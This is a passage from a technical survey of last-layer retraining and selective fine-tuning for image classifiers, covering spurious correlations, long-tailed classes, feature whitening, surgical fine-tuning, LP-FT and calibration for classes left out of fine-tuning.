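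On the texture test, retraining the last layer achieved a smaller share of the gain that full training can. The test uses images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of these images that a classifier labels by shape, among those it labels by either shape or texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 relies mostly on texture. To change this, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on stylised ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which an artistic filter replaces each image's natural texture. They compared the result with networks trained in full on the same images.

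| What was trained | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary images | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| New head only, stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| New head only, both kinds | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Whole network, stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Whole network, both kinds | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

Training a new linear head on the ordinary network's existing features increased shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, so those features contained some shape information that the original head had underused. Training the full network on stylised images produced a shape bias of 81.4 per cent, and a new linear head on the existing features could not achieve most of that increase.

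Kirichenko and colleagues also present the method as a way to improve robustness to corruptions, but the gain was small. A head trained on both ordinary and stylised images added 0.9 points on corrupted images, while training the whole network on them added 5.9. A head trained only on stylised images did worse than the original on corrupted images and lost 11 points on ordinary ImageNet. Weakness to corruption seems to lie mainly in the features, unlike the reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds.

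### A forerunner for rare classes

Retraining the head was already an established remedy for a related problem, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 images per class. They then froze the feature extractor, reset the head to random weights and retrained it on the same images, sampling every class equally often.

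Retraining only the head of a ResNeXt-50 network raised overall accuracy from 44.4 to 49.5 per cent. Accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images rose from 7.7 to 27.0 per cent, while accuracy on classes with more than 100 images fell by about 4 points. As on Waterbirds, retraining more layers did not improve accuracy further. Retraining the last block together with the head gave 48.9 per cent overall, and retraining the whole network at the normal learning rate gave 46.3.

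Kang and colleagues traced the problem to the lengths of the head's rows. Standard training gives frequent classes longer rows, which tend to produce higher scores. They could correct much of this without any retraining by dividing each row by a power of its own length:

$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert^{\tau}}, \qquad 0 < \tau < 1.$$

Suppose a frequent class has a row of length 4 and a rare class has a row of length 1. With $\tau = 0.5$, the lengths become 2 and 1, so the frequent class's row is only twice as long instead of four times. This correction reached 49.4 per cent overall, about the same as retraining. Head retraining is still used for rare classes, and *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) combines it with a first stage whose loss accounts for class frequencies.

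Balancing the classes does not remove a spurious correlation. If waterbirds and landbirds appear equally often but 95 per cent of each still have the matching background, the background predicts the label as well as before. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied the 2019 method to Waterbirds and CelebA, it reached worst-group accuracies of only 74.5 and 52.9 per cent, while their own method reached 92.9 and 88.3. Balancing groups instead of classes on the same training images raised the lower figures only to 76.5 and 56.1 per cent. The larger gains came when they fitted the head on held-out images and discarded surplus images from the large groups, instead of drawing images from the small groups more often. But *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), a study that included medical data, found that Deep Feature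 Reweighting remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

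## Why last-layer retraining works, and where it fails

Deep Feature Reweighting fits the new head to data with equally sized groups. In *Towards last-layer retraining for group robustness with fewer annotations* (2023), LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported that retraining the head seemed to raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were a random part of the training set, with the same group imbalance. They called this a "free lunch". The result was puzzling because, in the earlier example with one bird feature and one background feature, refitting the head on such data increased the weight of the background.

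LaBonte and Muthukumar later worked on the puzzle again with Hill and colleagues. They proposed an explanation, found evidence against it, and replaced it with a simpler one.

### An explanation that failed

The first explanation for why last-layer retraining works started from neural collapse. If training pulls the features of all waterbird images towards one mean, and 95 per cent of those images have water backgrounds, the mean mostly reflects birds on water. A last layer aligned with this mean will tend to classify birds on water as waterbirds. Held-out images weren't used in training, so their features should still be spread out, and a last layer fitted to them might separate the classes better.

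The other half of the explanation is which boundary retraining finds. When a linear head can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the maximum-margin head, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, for some kinds of data, this head has the highest worst-group accuracy.

Hill and colleagues looked for collapse by training networks on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI for more than three times the usual number of steps. The measure of collapse fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, well above zero. Its values on training and held-out data differed by less than a factor of ten.

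This test could be more direct. For ResNet-50, it measured all 100,352 values per image in the 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values, but the head receives only the average of each map. Two photographs with a duck in different corners can differ greatly in the full maps and very little in the averages, so the features that the head uses may have collapsed further than the measurements suggest.

The evidence on margins also went against the hypothesis. Each group's smallest margin in the held-out data poorly predicted the group's test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53 over three training runs. The new heads also had not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. In theory, their distance from that solution may shrink only in proportion to $\log\log t/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. This expression is 0.28 after a thousand steps and still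 0.19 after a million.

### Better balance in the held-out data

Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, the size of the rare groups divided by the size of the common ones. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the classes equally large and the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, the networks with standard training also used the held-out data. On Waterbirds, for example, they trained one network on 80 per cent of the data and fitted a new head to the other 20 per cent, then compared it with a network trained on all the data.

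The new head gave clear gains only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it did worse than standard training when the held-out set was less balanced. Its worst-group accuracy was similar to that of a whole network trained at the same group ratio, especially on CivilComments.

The worst-group accuracies of retrained and standard networks had an average correlation of 0.93 on Waterbirds and 0.997 on CivilComments, but only 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. Scores can correlate without being equal, and there were only five ratios to compare. The gain also appeared and disappeared as the balance changed, which is stronger evidence. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern with a transformer on the two image datasets.

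But equally sized groups aren't always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1, which agrees with other work suggesting that this dataset needs more examples from the common groups.

When the data kept the benchmarks' ordinary proportions, with no balancing, a new head either did worse than standard training or came within one standard deviation of it. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains on Waterbirds to held-out images from the validation set, where each class appears equally often on both backgrounds. They attribute the gains on CelebA and CivilComments to a poor class-balancing method, which had weakened the original networks and left more room for a new head to improve on them.

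### Balancing groups without group labels

Balancing the classes needs only the class labels, but it also changes the balance between groups. The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. If we keep a random 1,113 of the landbirds, about 1,057 will be on land and 56 on water. The smallest group is then 5.3 per cent the size of the largest, instead of 1.6 per cent.

This improves the group ratio but leaves the spurious correlation in place. It also discards about 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, which are valuable because they contradict that correlation. Hill and colleagues blame this loss of rare images for the method's poor results when they trained whole networks on Waterbirds.

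Drawing the rare class more often or multiplying its loss balances the classes without discarding data. But both methods can sharply reduce worst-group accuracy as a whole network trains, especially on CelebA and CivilComments. Training only the last layer on frozen features is more stable. On CelebA, whole networks trained with a weighted loss did very badly, but retraining their last layer with class balancing brought them to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network.

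Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes further by giving more weight to held-out examples that the original network handles badly. As Hill and colleagues describe it, the weight of example $i$ is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma \hat p_i)}{\sum_{j}\beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma \hat p_j)}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the original network gave to the correct class, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. $\gamma \geq 0$ controls how strongly the weights favour difficult examples. At $\gamma = 0$, the formula only balances the classes.

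Suppose the held-out set has 95 waterbirds on water, each with $\hat p = 0.95$, and five on land, each with $\hat p = 0.05$. A bird on land then has $e^{0.9\gamma}$ times the weight of a bird on water. With $\gamma = 3.3$, this factor is about 19, so the five birds on land have about the same total weight as the 95 on water, even though nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

The result depends on how well the original network's errors identify the rare groups. A mislabelled landbird or a blurred photograph can receive as much weight as a duck in a forest. These methods gain by improving the balance between groups indirectly, so Hill and colleagues expect Deep Feature Reweighting, which balances the groups exactly, to be roughly their upper limit.

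### What the features must contain

Better-balanced data explains why the new head weights the features differently, but not why the network learned useful features in the first place. For retraining to work, the feature extractor must have learned the core feature, that feature must be recoverable from a weighted sum of the extractor's outputs, and the new data must break the spurious correlation. Hill and colleagues point out that theory does not yet explain why standard training learns core features alongside spurious ones.

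Last-layer retraining generally works on the usual benchmarks. Izmailov and colleagues found that specialised training had little advantage once all the networks had new last layers. Training only a new last layer also gave similar results to training the whole network at the same group ratio, which suggests that imbalance in the first stage did little damage to the features.

Le and colleagues tested Deep Feature Reweighting on photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to separate malignant lesions from benign ones. Coloured patches are stuck to the skin in nearly half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. To get balanced data for retraining and testing, they added patches digitally to some malignant images. The new head was fitted to 240 images, 60 from each group, with these results:

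| Group | Accuracy with original head | Accuracy with new head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a worst-group gain of about 21 points, measured on the group that was worst under the original head. But the new head does worst on a different group, benign lesions without a patch, so the lowest group accuracy rises by about 13 points.

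The patches do not seem to have been the main reason for the errors on malignant lesions. If the original network had relied heavily on patches as a sign of a benign lesion, adding one to a malignant lesion should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy was practically the same with and without a patch. The training set had over seven benign images for each malignant one, and a last layer fitted to equal numbers of each will classify more lesions as malignant. This could explain much of the gain in accuracy on malignant lesions and the drop on benign ones.

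After retraining, accuracy in both classes was higher with a patch than without one, possibly because the patches on malignant lesions were all added digitally, while those on benign lesions were real. The new head could have learned to tell the digital patches from the real ones, which would mean the retraining data had introduced a new spurious correlation.

Le and colleagues also examined individual features with activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a feature responds to. The new head gave zero weight to 96 per cent of the features, including some that responded mainly to patches. It kept some that responded only to the lesion, but also others that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

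A linear head can't split such a mixed feature into its two parts. It can subtract another feature that responds only to patches, but this works only if the two features' responses to patches are proportional. The core information may therefore be present in a form that the head can't isolate. The activation maps come from a few examples in one dataset, and Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not hold for other data.

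### When the new data are the problem

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several remedies with very little data. They trained small residual networks from random weights. Most datasets had 800 training images, including eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images, including two in each rare group.

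The tasks were to judge the brightness of a small square, whether a person was smiling or blond, whether tissue contained cancer, and how mature an ovarian follicle was. The spurious features were the brightness of the background, the strength of a watermark, gender, the hospital's colour cast and the size of the follicle. In the "symmetric" versions, the spurious feature matched the class in 98 per cent of the images in both classes. In the "asymmetric" versions, the spurious feature was split 98 per cent to 2 in one class and evenly in the other. The follicle data kept their natural imbalance.

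Delzer and Bender applied Deep Feature Reweighting by further training the existing head on a balanced selection of the original training images, usually 32 in total. The standard procedure fits a new head to held-out images, and they acknowledge that their change probably weakened the method.

Another method in the study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, also trained only the last layer, but on additional images. A generative model altered each image until the classifier changed its answer. A second network, trained on balanced data and standing in for a human expert, then checked whether the true class had changed. If the class had not changed, the altered image was added to the training data with its original label. The table compares the worst-group accuracies of the two methods.

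| Dataset | Original network | Head trained on balanced training images | Head trained with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 67.9% |
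| Cancer, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 45.9% |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

On the asymmetric smiling data, the two methods used the same frozen features and changed the same layer, but the first reached 1.5 per cent and the second 84.4. The features therefore contained enough information for a much better head, but the 32 training images were not enough to find it. The comparison is unequal because the network used in the second method had learned from balanced data that the first method never received.

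Retraining the head on balanced training images can also fail because the network has already memorised them. The original network for asymmetric smiling classified every rare training image correctly, so these images left little error for further training to correct. The follicle network classified only 49 per cent of its worst group correctly in training, and its head improved by 23 points on new images. It also had 93 images per group instead of eight, which probably helped. Memorisation isn't the whole explanation, because the head for the asymmetric squares improved by 38 points even though the original network had fitted all its training images.

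Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the group labels by clustering maps of the image regions behind each prediction. They report that this gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On the follicles, Deep Feature Reweighting reached an accuracy, averaged over the groups, of 82.7 per cent with true labels and 76.1 per cent with inferred ones. Even with true labels, two validation images per rare group are too few to choose settings reliably.

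### How much weight to give rare examples

If discarding common examples wastes data, giving rare ones more weight seems preferable. The usual weight is the ratio of the class sizes, so a class with a fifth of the data gets a weight of 4. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too small when there are few examples per feature. They analyse two classes whose features form round Gaussian clouds of equal width, and fit the head with squared error. For a rare class with share $\pi_+$ and a common class with share $\pi_-$, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

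$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{d}{n},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of retraining examples. With $\pi_+ = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the weight is 7 instead of 4. If the class means are each 2 units from the midpoint between them and the clouds have a standard deviation of 1, the formulas give an error of 5.5 per cent for both classes. Discarding common examples until the classes are equal gives 9.1 per cent.

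The formula requires $\delta < 2\pi_+$, so the number of features must be less than twice the number of rare examples. Otherwise, no finite weight equalises the errors. A head with 2,048 features would need more than 1,024 rare examples, far more than most retraining sets contain.

Real features overlap heavily, however, so Stromberg and colleagues count only the directions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variance. They counted three when classifying straight hair in CelebA, where 21 per cent of the images show it. With 20 retraining images, the formula raises the weight from 3.8 to 5.3, which greatly improved the result for the worse class. With 1,000 images, the formula barely changes the weight, and neither weight was the best in practice. On aeroplanes and trucks from CIFAR-10, the formula predicted the best weight quite well, although the smallest samples had only one or two aeroplanes.

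These experiments balance classes rather than groups, although the theory can be extended to groups. Their results also seem to conflict with those of Hill and colleagues, who found that discarding data worked better than weighting when they balanced groups on CelebA. This is possibly because the theory assumes the head cannot separate the data perfectly. When it can, continued training without a regularization penalty leads to the same boundary however the examples are weighted.

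### Whitening the features

A linear head can also favour a spurious feature because that feature varies more than the others. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the usual penalty on squared weights. Suppose the background feature has a standard deviation of 5 and the body feature has a standard deviation of 1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, the background needs a weight of 0.2 and the body a weight of 1. The squared weights are 0.04 and 1, so the penalty for using the body is 25 times as large.

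More generally, let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along their $k$-th main direction, and let $v_k$ be the effect on the score of moving one standard deviation in that direction. The penalty is then

$$\tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\tau$ sets its strength. Whitening rescales the features so that every main direction has variance 1, which makes all the directions equally expensive.

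Standardising each feature separately is not enough, because features can be correlated. If 100 standardised features all carry the same background signal, their shared direction still has a variance of 100. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the shared direction to a variance of 1. It needs careful variance estimates, because dividing by a value close to zero would turn noise into a large feature.

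Holstege and colleagues fitted class-balanced heads to the original training features, without group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with leaving them unprocessed, and by 23.6 points compared with standardising them. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

On Waterbirds, whitening made a large difference without changing the group balance of the data. Group balance accounts well for the differences between heads fitted in the same way, but how the fitting treats large and small features also matters.

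Whitening also improved Deep Feature Reweighting and automatic feature reweighting on Waterbirds, but the differences on the other two datasets were not significant. The Waterbirds results are hard to compare with earlier ones because this version of the dataset has an unbalanced validation set, with only 13 images in the smallest group. The study also used some group labels for automatic feature reweighting, because it chose that method's settings by worst-group accuracy.

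The method relies on the spurious feature having a large variance. If the core feature varies most, whitening removes a difference in variance that was helping the classifier. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the method did not help on MultiNLI because negation words, the spurious feature there, may not have a large variance and may sometimes be needed to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

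## Choosing which layers to fine-tune for a given change in the data

A new head can only reweight the features it receives, so it helps little when a change in the data, such as heavy image noise, corrupts those features. With some labelled examples of the new data, one can train a different part of the network instead. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared which part to train in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained a network on a large source dataset, fine-tuned one part of it on a small target dataset with the rest frozen, and measured accuracy on other target images. They call this surgical fine-tuning, and it keeps the trained head and resets no layers.

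### Which part to tune

Lee and colleagues sorted seven shifts into three kinds. In input-level shifts, the images look different but show the same things. Their examples were the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10C and in ImageNet-C, its larger counterpart. In feature-level shifts, the classes stay the same but their subtypes change. The class "vegetables" in Entity-30 contains different vegetables in the source and target data, and the animal classes in Living-17 differ in the same way. In output-level shifts, the relation between features and labels changes. The artificial CIFAR-Flip reverses the numbering of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Waterbirds and CelebA, with target sets balanced across groups, are the other output-level shifts.

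The target sets were small, with 1,000 images for CIFAR-10C and 400 for Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues tuned one part of a ResNet at a time, either a stage (one of three or four large groups of residual blocks) or the head.

| Data | Best part to tune | No fine-tuning | Whole network tuned | Best part tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C | First stage | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | First stage | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
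| Living-17 | Middle or later stage | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | Middle or later stage | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | Head | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | Head | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | Head | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

The starting figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are probably worst-group accuracies, although the paper calls all of these figures average accuracies. A two-class network is unlikely to average 32 per cent over balanced groups.

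Most of the improvement came from having labelled target data. Tuning only the right part of the network added between 0.4 and 7.9 points over tuning all of it, and the smallest gain is within the margin of error. The largest gain was on CIFAR-Flip, where reversing the order of the head's ten rows would solve the task exactly. On CIFAR-10C, the advantage of tuning only the first stage shrank as the number of target images grew.

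In a more controlled test, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network and then tuned one part at a time. Tuning the damaged part always restored accuracy to about 92 per cent. When the first stage was damaged, tuning only the head gave 33.7 per cent accuracy. But when the head was damaged, tuning the last stage worked as well as tuning the head (92.0 and 91.8 per cent). Lower layers can adapt to a bad head, as they did to the fixed random heads of Hoffer and colleagues, but the head can compensate little for damage far below it.

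### Why one part can be enough

A shift in the data may alter only one step of the process that produces images and labels. A dirty lens, for example, changes the pixels of a photograph but not the shape of the duck in it, and a new labelling rule changes only the labels. If a network roughly reverses this process, then only the layers that correspond to the altered step need fine-tuning. Training the other layers on a few hundred examples risks making them worse at what they already do well.

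Lee and colleagues make this precise for a two-layer network, $f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ sets negative values to zero. Suppose the network is perfect on the source data, and a corruption turns every input $x$ into $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. Replacing the first layer $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the corruption exactly, because $BA^{-1}Ax = Bx$. Replacing only the head $v$ may not be enough. For example, if all the features were positive and $A$ flips the sign of every input, $\phi$ now sets every feature to zero, so the network outputs zero with any head.

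If the inputs stay the same and every label $y$ becomes $ty$, changing the head from $v$ to $tv$ corrects the output exactly. Tuning only the first layer may not work. For example, if $t = -1$ and all the weights in $v$ are positive, no change to the first layer can make the output negative.

These results show which layer can fit the new data, but training both layers could find the same solutions. Lee and colleagues therefore also prove that in some cases training only the first layer reaches zero error on the target distribution, with high probability, and training both layers never does.

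For example, a network with one feature and no $\phi$ might have first-layer weights $(1, 1, 0)$ and a head of 1, so that it computes $x_1 + x_2$. This was correct on the source data, where $x_3$ was always zero. The true rule is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and the few target examples vary in $x_1$ and $x_3$ but all have $x_2 = 0$. Training the first layer alone changes only the weight on $x_3$, from 0 to 1, and the network is then correct everywhere. If both layers train in very small steps, the head grows to 1.19, and the weights on $x_1$ and $x_3$ end at 0.84. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 1 because no target example involves it. The network now computes $x_1 + 1.19x_2 + x_3$, so its coefficient on $x_2$, which was correct before fine-tuning, is wrong.

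The theorem covers linear networks and a distribution constructed for the purpose. It shows that full fine-tuning can perform worse in this way, but not how often it does.

### Selecting layers by their gradients

To find the best part by trial, one has to fine-tune the network once for every part and compare the results on held-out target images. Lee and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one run, Auto-RGN. For each set of weights $\theta$ with gradient $g$, it computes the relative gradient norm

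$$\mathrm{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}.$$

At every epoch, Auto-RGN divides the length of each layer's gradient by the length of its weights, rescales these ratios to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies each layer's learning rate by its ratio. Suppose two layers have gradients of length 0.5, but the weights of one have length 10 and those of the other length 50. The ratios before rescaling are 0.05 and 0.01, so the layer with the smaller weights trains faster. The idea is that a layer with a large gradient relative to its weights needs to change to fit the new data.

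Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, and in the noise test it gave the largest learning rates to the damaged part. On the four input-level and feature-level shifts, it came within 1.4 points of the best manual choice or slightly exceeded it. The gap was larger where only the head needed to change, at 1.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA and 6.1 on CIFAR-Flip. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it did no better than full fine-tuning, possibly because it lowers layers' learning rates without freezing them, so the features still drift.

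When the target data have no labels, a large gradient is a less obvious guide to which layers to fine-tune. *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) instead selects the layer with the lowest gradient norm for each batch of test images, on the grounds that that layer needs the least adaptation. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that the best layers depend on the loss function as well as on the shift.

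Adapting the wrong layers can greatly reduce accuracy in this setting. Lee and colleagues adapted a transformer to ImageNet-C by making its predictions more confident and more consistent across altered copies of each test image. When they let the changes accumulate over all layers, accuracy fell from 46.5 to 1.8 per cent. When they adapted only the first block, accuracy rose to 49.0 per cent.

### How a new head distorts good features

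Surgical fine-tuning starts with a head that already works, but a network that has to learn new classes needs a new one. If all layers train from the start, the features first move along $W^{\top}(y-q)$, where the new head's weights $W$ and predictions $q$ are both arbitrary. In *Efficient Neural Task Adaptation by Maximum Entropy Initialization*, Varno, Haji Soleimani and colleagues (2019) estimated that noise made up 35 per cent of the first error signal's energy (its summed squares) for a ResNet-50 with a new head for CIFAR-10.

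Kumar and colleagues showed in their two-layer linear model, $f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$, why this harms performance on shifted data. For a training example with error $r = y - v^{\top}Bx$ and loss $r^2$, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the two layers by

$$\Delta B = 2\eta\, r\, v\, x^{\top}, \qquad \Delta v = 2\eta\, r\, Bx.$$

If an input $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, its features change by $\Delta B\,u = 2\eta\, r\, v\,(x^{\top}u)$, which is zero because $x^{\top}u = 0$. Training therefore changes the features of the training inputs but not those of $u$, although both go through the same head.

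The two layers also change together. In the limit of very small steps, $vv^{\top} - BB^{\top}$ stays constant. With one feature, this quantity is $v^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2$, where $b$ is the single row of $B$. A head that starts near zero can therefore grow only if the feature's weights also grow, and those weights can grow only in directions that occur in the training data.

This explains the numbers in the opening example, where the rule is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and the feature is $x_1 + x_2$. The head starts at zero, so the constant is $0 - 2 = -2$. Since the weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, the weight $b_1$ on $x_1$ must satisfy $v^2 - b_1^2 = -1$. Fitting the training data also requires $vb_1 = 2$, which gives $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$.

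If we train the head alone first, it reaches 2. Every training error is then zero, so training both layers afterwards leaves the ideal feature unchanged. This is why Kumar and colleagues fit a linear head on frozen features before training the whole network from there, a method they call LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning).

Varno and colleagues instead proposed choosing the new head's starting weights so that all classes get equal scores and the error in the first step does not reach the features. A head of zeros has this property, since $W^{\top}(y-q)$ is then zero. But the example above also starts from a head of zeros, and the feature still ends up distorted, because blocking the noise in the first step does not stop the head and features from growing together in later steps.

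Early stopping doesn't solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, when fine-tuning starts from perfect features and a random or zero head, the error on shifted data stays above zero throughout. Their guarantee for LP-FT also assumes perfect features, in which case linear probing alone would be enough. Experiments are needed to show whether LP-FT helps with imperfect features.

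### Probing, fine-tuning, or both

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts. The networks trained only on familiar data, such as sketches of objects or satellite images of North America. The shifted test data were then photographs and paintings of the same objects, or satellite images of Africa and Europe. This differs from surgical fine-tuning, which uses labelled examples of the shifted data. The average accuracies were:

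| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was better than probing on familiar data but 7 points worse on shifted data, though the gap varied widely. Networks trained on sketches scored 79.7 per cent on other kinds of image after probing and 55.5 per cent after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely copy how the original datasets were made. It was also better when the original features were of lower quality, as the theory predicts.

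Fine-tuning's accuracy on the shifted test data rose only to 61.3 per cent, against 67.1 for probing, when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen using that same data, which nobody could do in practice. So overfitting late in training doesn't explain the gap.

On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images farther than those of shifted images, as predicted, with average distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167. But the difference was far smaller than in the linear model, where the features of inputs at right angles to the training data don't move at all. Linear probing before fine-tuning (LP-FT) reduced both distances to about 0.001, so its benefit may come mostly from changing the features less overall.

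The trade-off persists in larger models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives results for a large version of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and can classify without fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy there from 75.6 to 84.7 per cent, but lowered the average on four shifted versions from 72.0 to 65.2 per cent. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, a method called WiSE-FT, avoided this loss without freezing any layer, reaching 86.1 per cent on ImageNet and 75.8 per cent on the shifted versions.

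### When fine-tuning leaves out some classes

The update that leaves some features behind can also improve features for classes missing from the fine-tuning data. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, fine-tuned networks already trained on all the classes, using a new style of image and only some of the classes. In one experiment, they took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on paintings, cartoons or sketches of half the classes. Averaged over two such datasets, accuracy rose from 23.5 to 81.3 per cent on the classes used for fine-tuning and fell from 23.8 to 3.5 per cent on the absent classes.

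To check whether the features had deteriorated, Mai and colleagues ignored the head and assigned each image to the class whose mean features were nearest, computing the means from held-out images of every class. Accuracy on classes absent from the fine-tuning data rose from 32.5 to 50.5 per cent, so the features had improved even for those classes.

They explain this with the same linear algebra as above. When training on an image $x_i$ changes the first layer's weights, the features of another image $x$ change in proportion to $x_i^{\top}x$. A sketch of a duck, a class missing from the training data, resembles a sketch of a gull, so its features change along with the gull's. If both need the same correction for the new style, training on the gull also helps with the duck. In Kumar and colleagues' model, the harm comes from inputs with $x_i^{\top}x = 0$, whose features do not change.

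The head's scores explain why accuracy fell anyway. The probability of an absent class $c$ is a product:

$$p(c \mid x) = p(\text{absent} \mid x)\; p(c \mid x,\ \text{absent}).$$

Mai and colleagues found that the second factor still ranked the absent classes well, slightly better than before fine-tuning, but the first factor had become far too small. No training image has an absent class as its label, so each step changes that class's row of the head by $-\eta\, q_c\, h(x)$, which can only lower its score on that image. The rows of the absent classes move in similar directions, so their scores drop together and mostly keep their order.

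The correction adds one number $\gamma$ to the scores of all absent classes:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c\ \big(\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[c\ \text{is absent}]\big).$$

Suppose the fine-tuning data includes gulls but not ducks or geese. A sketch of a duck scores 6 for gull, 4 for duck and 2 for goose, so the network predicts "gull". Adding $\gamma = 3$ to the scores of the absent classes raises duck to 7 and goose to 5, which corrects the prediction to "duck". A sketch of a gull that scores 9 for gull and 3 for duck is still labeled correctly, because its duck score rises only to 6.

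Without images of the absent classes, $\gamma$ is hard to choose. One method uses the average gap, in the fine-tuning data, between the scores of wrong fine-tuning classes and those of absent classes. Another divides the fine-tuning classes into two sets, treats one as absent, and looks for the $\gamma$ that balances accuracy between them. On the ImageNet variants, the results were:

| Method | Fine-tuning classes | Absent classes | All classes |
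|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
| Corrected by average gap | 80.3% | 30.5% | 55.9% |
| Corrected by balancing | 60.1% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

The correction recovers more accuracy than the network had lost, but it does not work as well as training on images of the absent classes. It can also overcorrect, and on eight other tasks the balancing method lowered overall accuracy from 62.8 to 57.4 per cent, slightly below the level before fine-tuning.

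Freezing either the features or the head worked less well than fine-tuning the whole network. With frozen features, learning the new style did not improve accuracy on classes absent from the fine-tuning data. With a frozen head, nearest-mean accuracy on absent classes reached only 36.3 per cent on the ImageNet variants, and it fell below its original level on photographs and drawings of household objects. Mai and colleagues suspect that a network with a frozen head can lower the scores of absent classes only by changing its features. Full fine-tuning helped less when there were few fine-tuning classes or when they differed greatly from the absent ones. Some optimisers also needed low learning rates.

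### Layer choice in pretrained transformers

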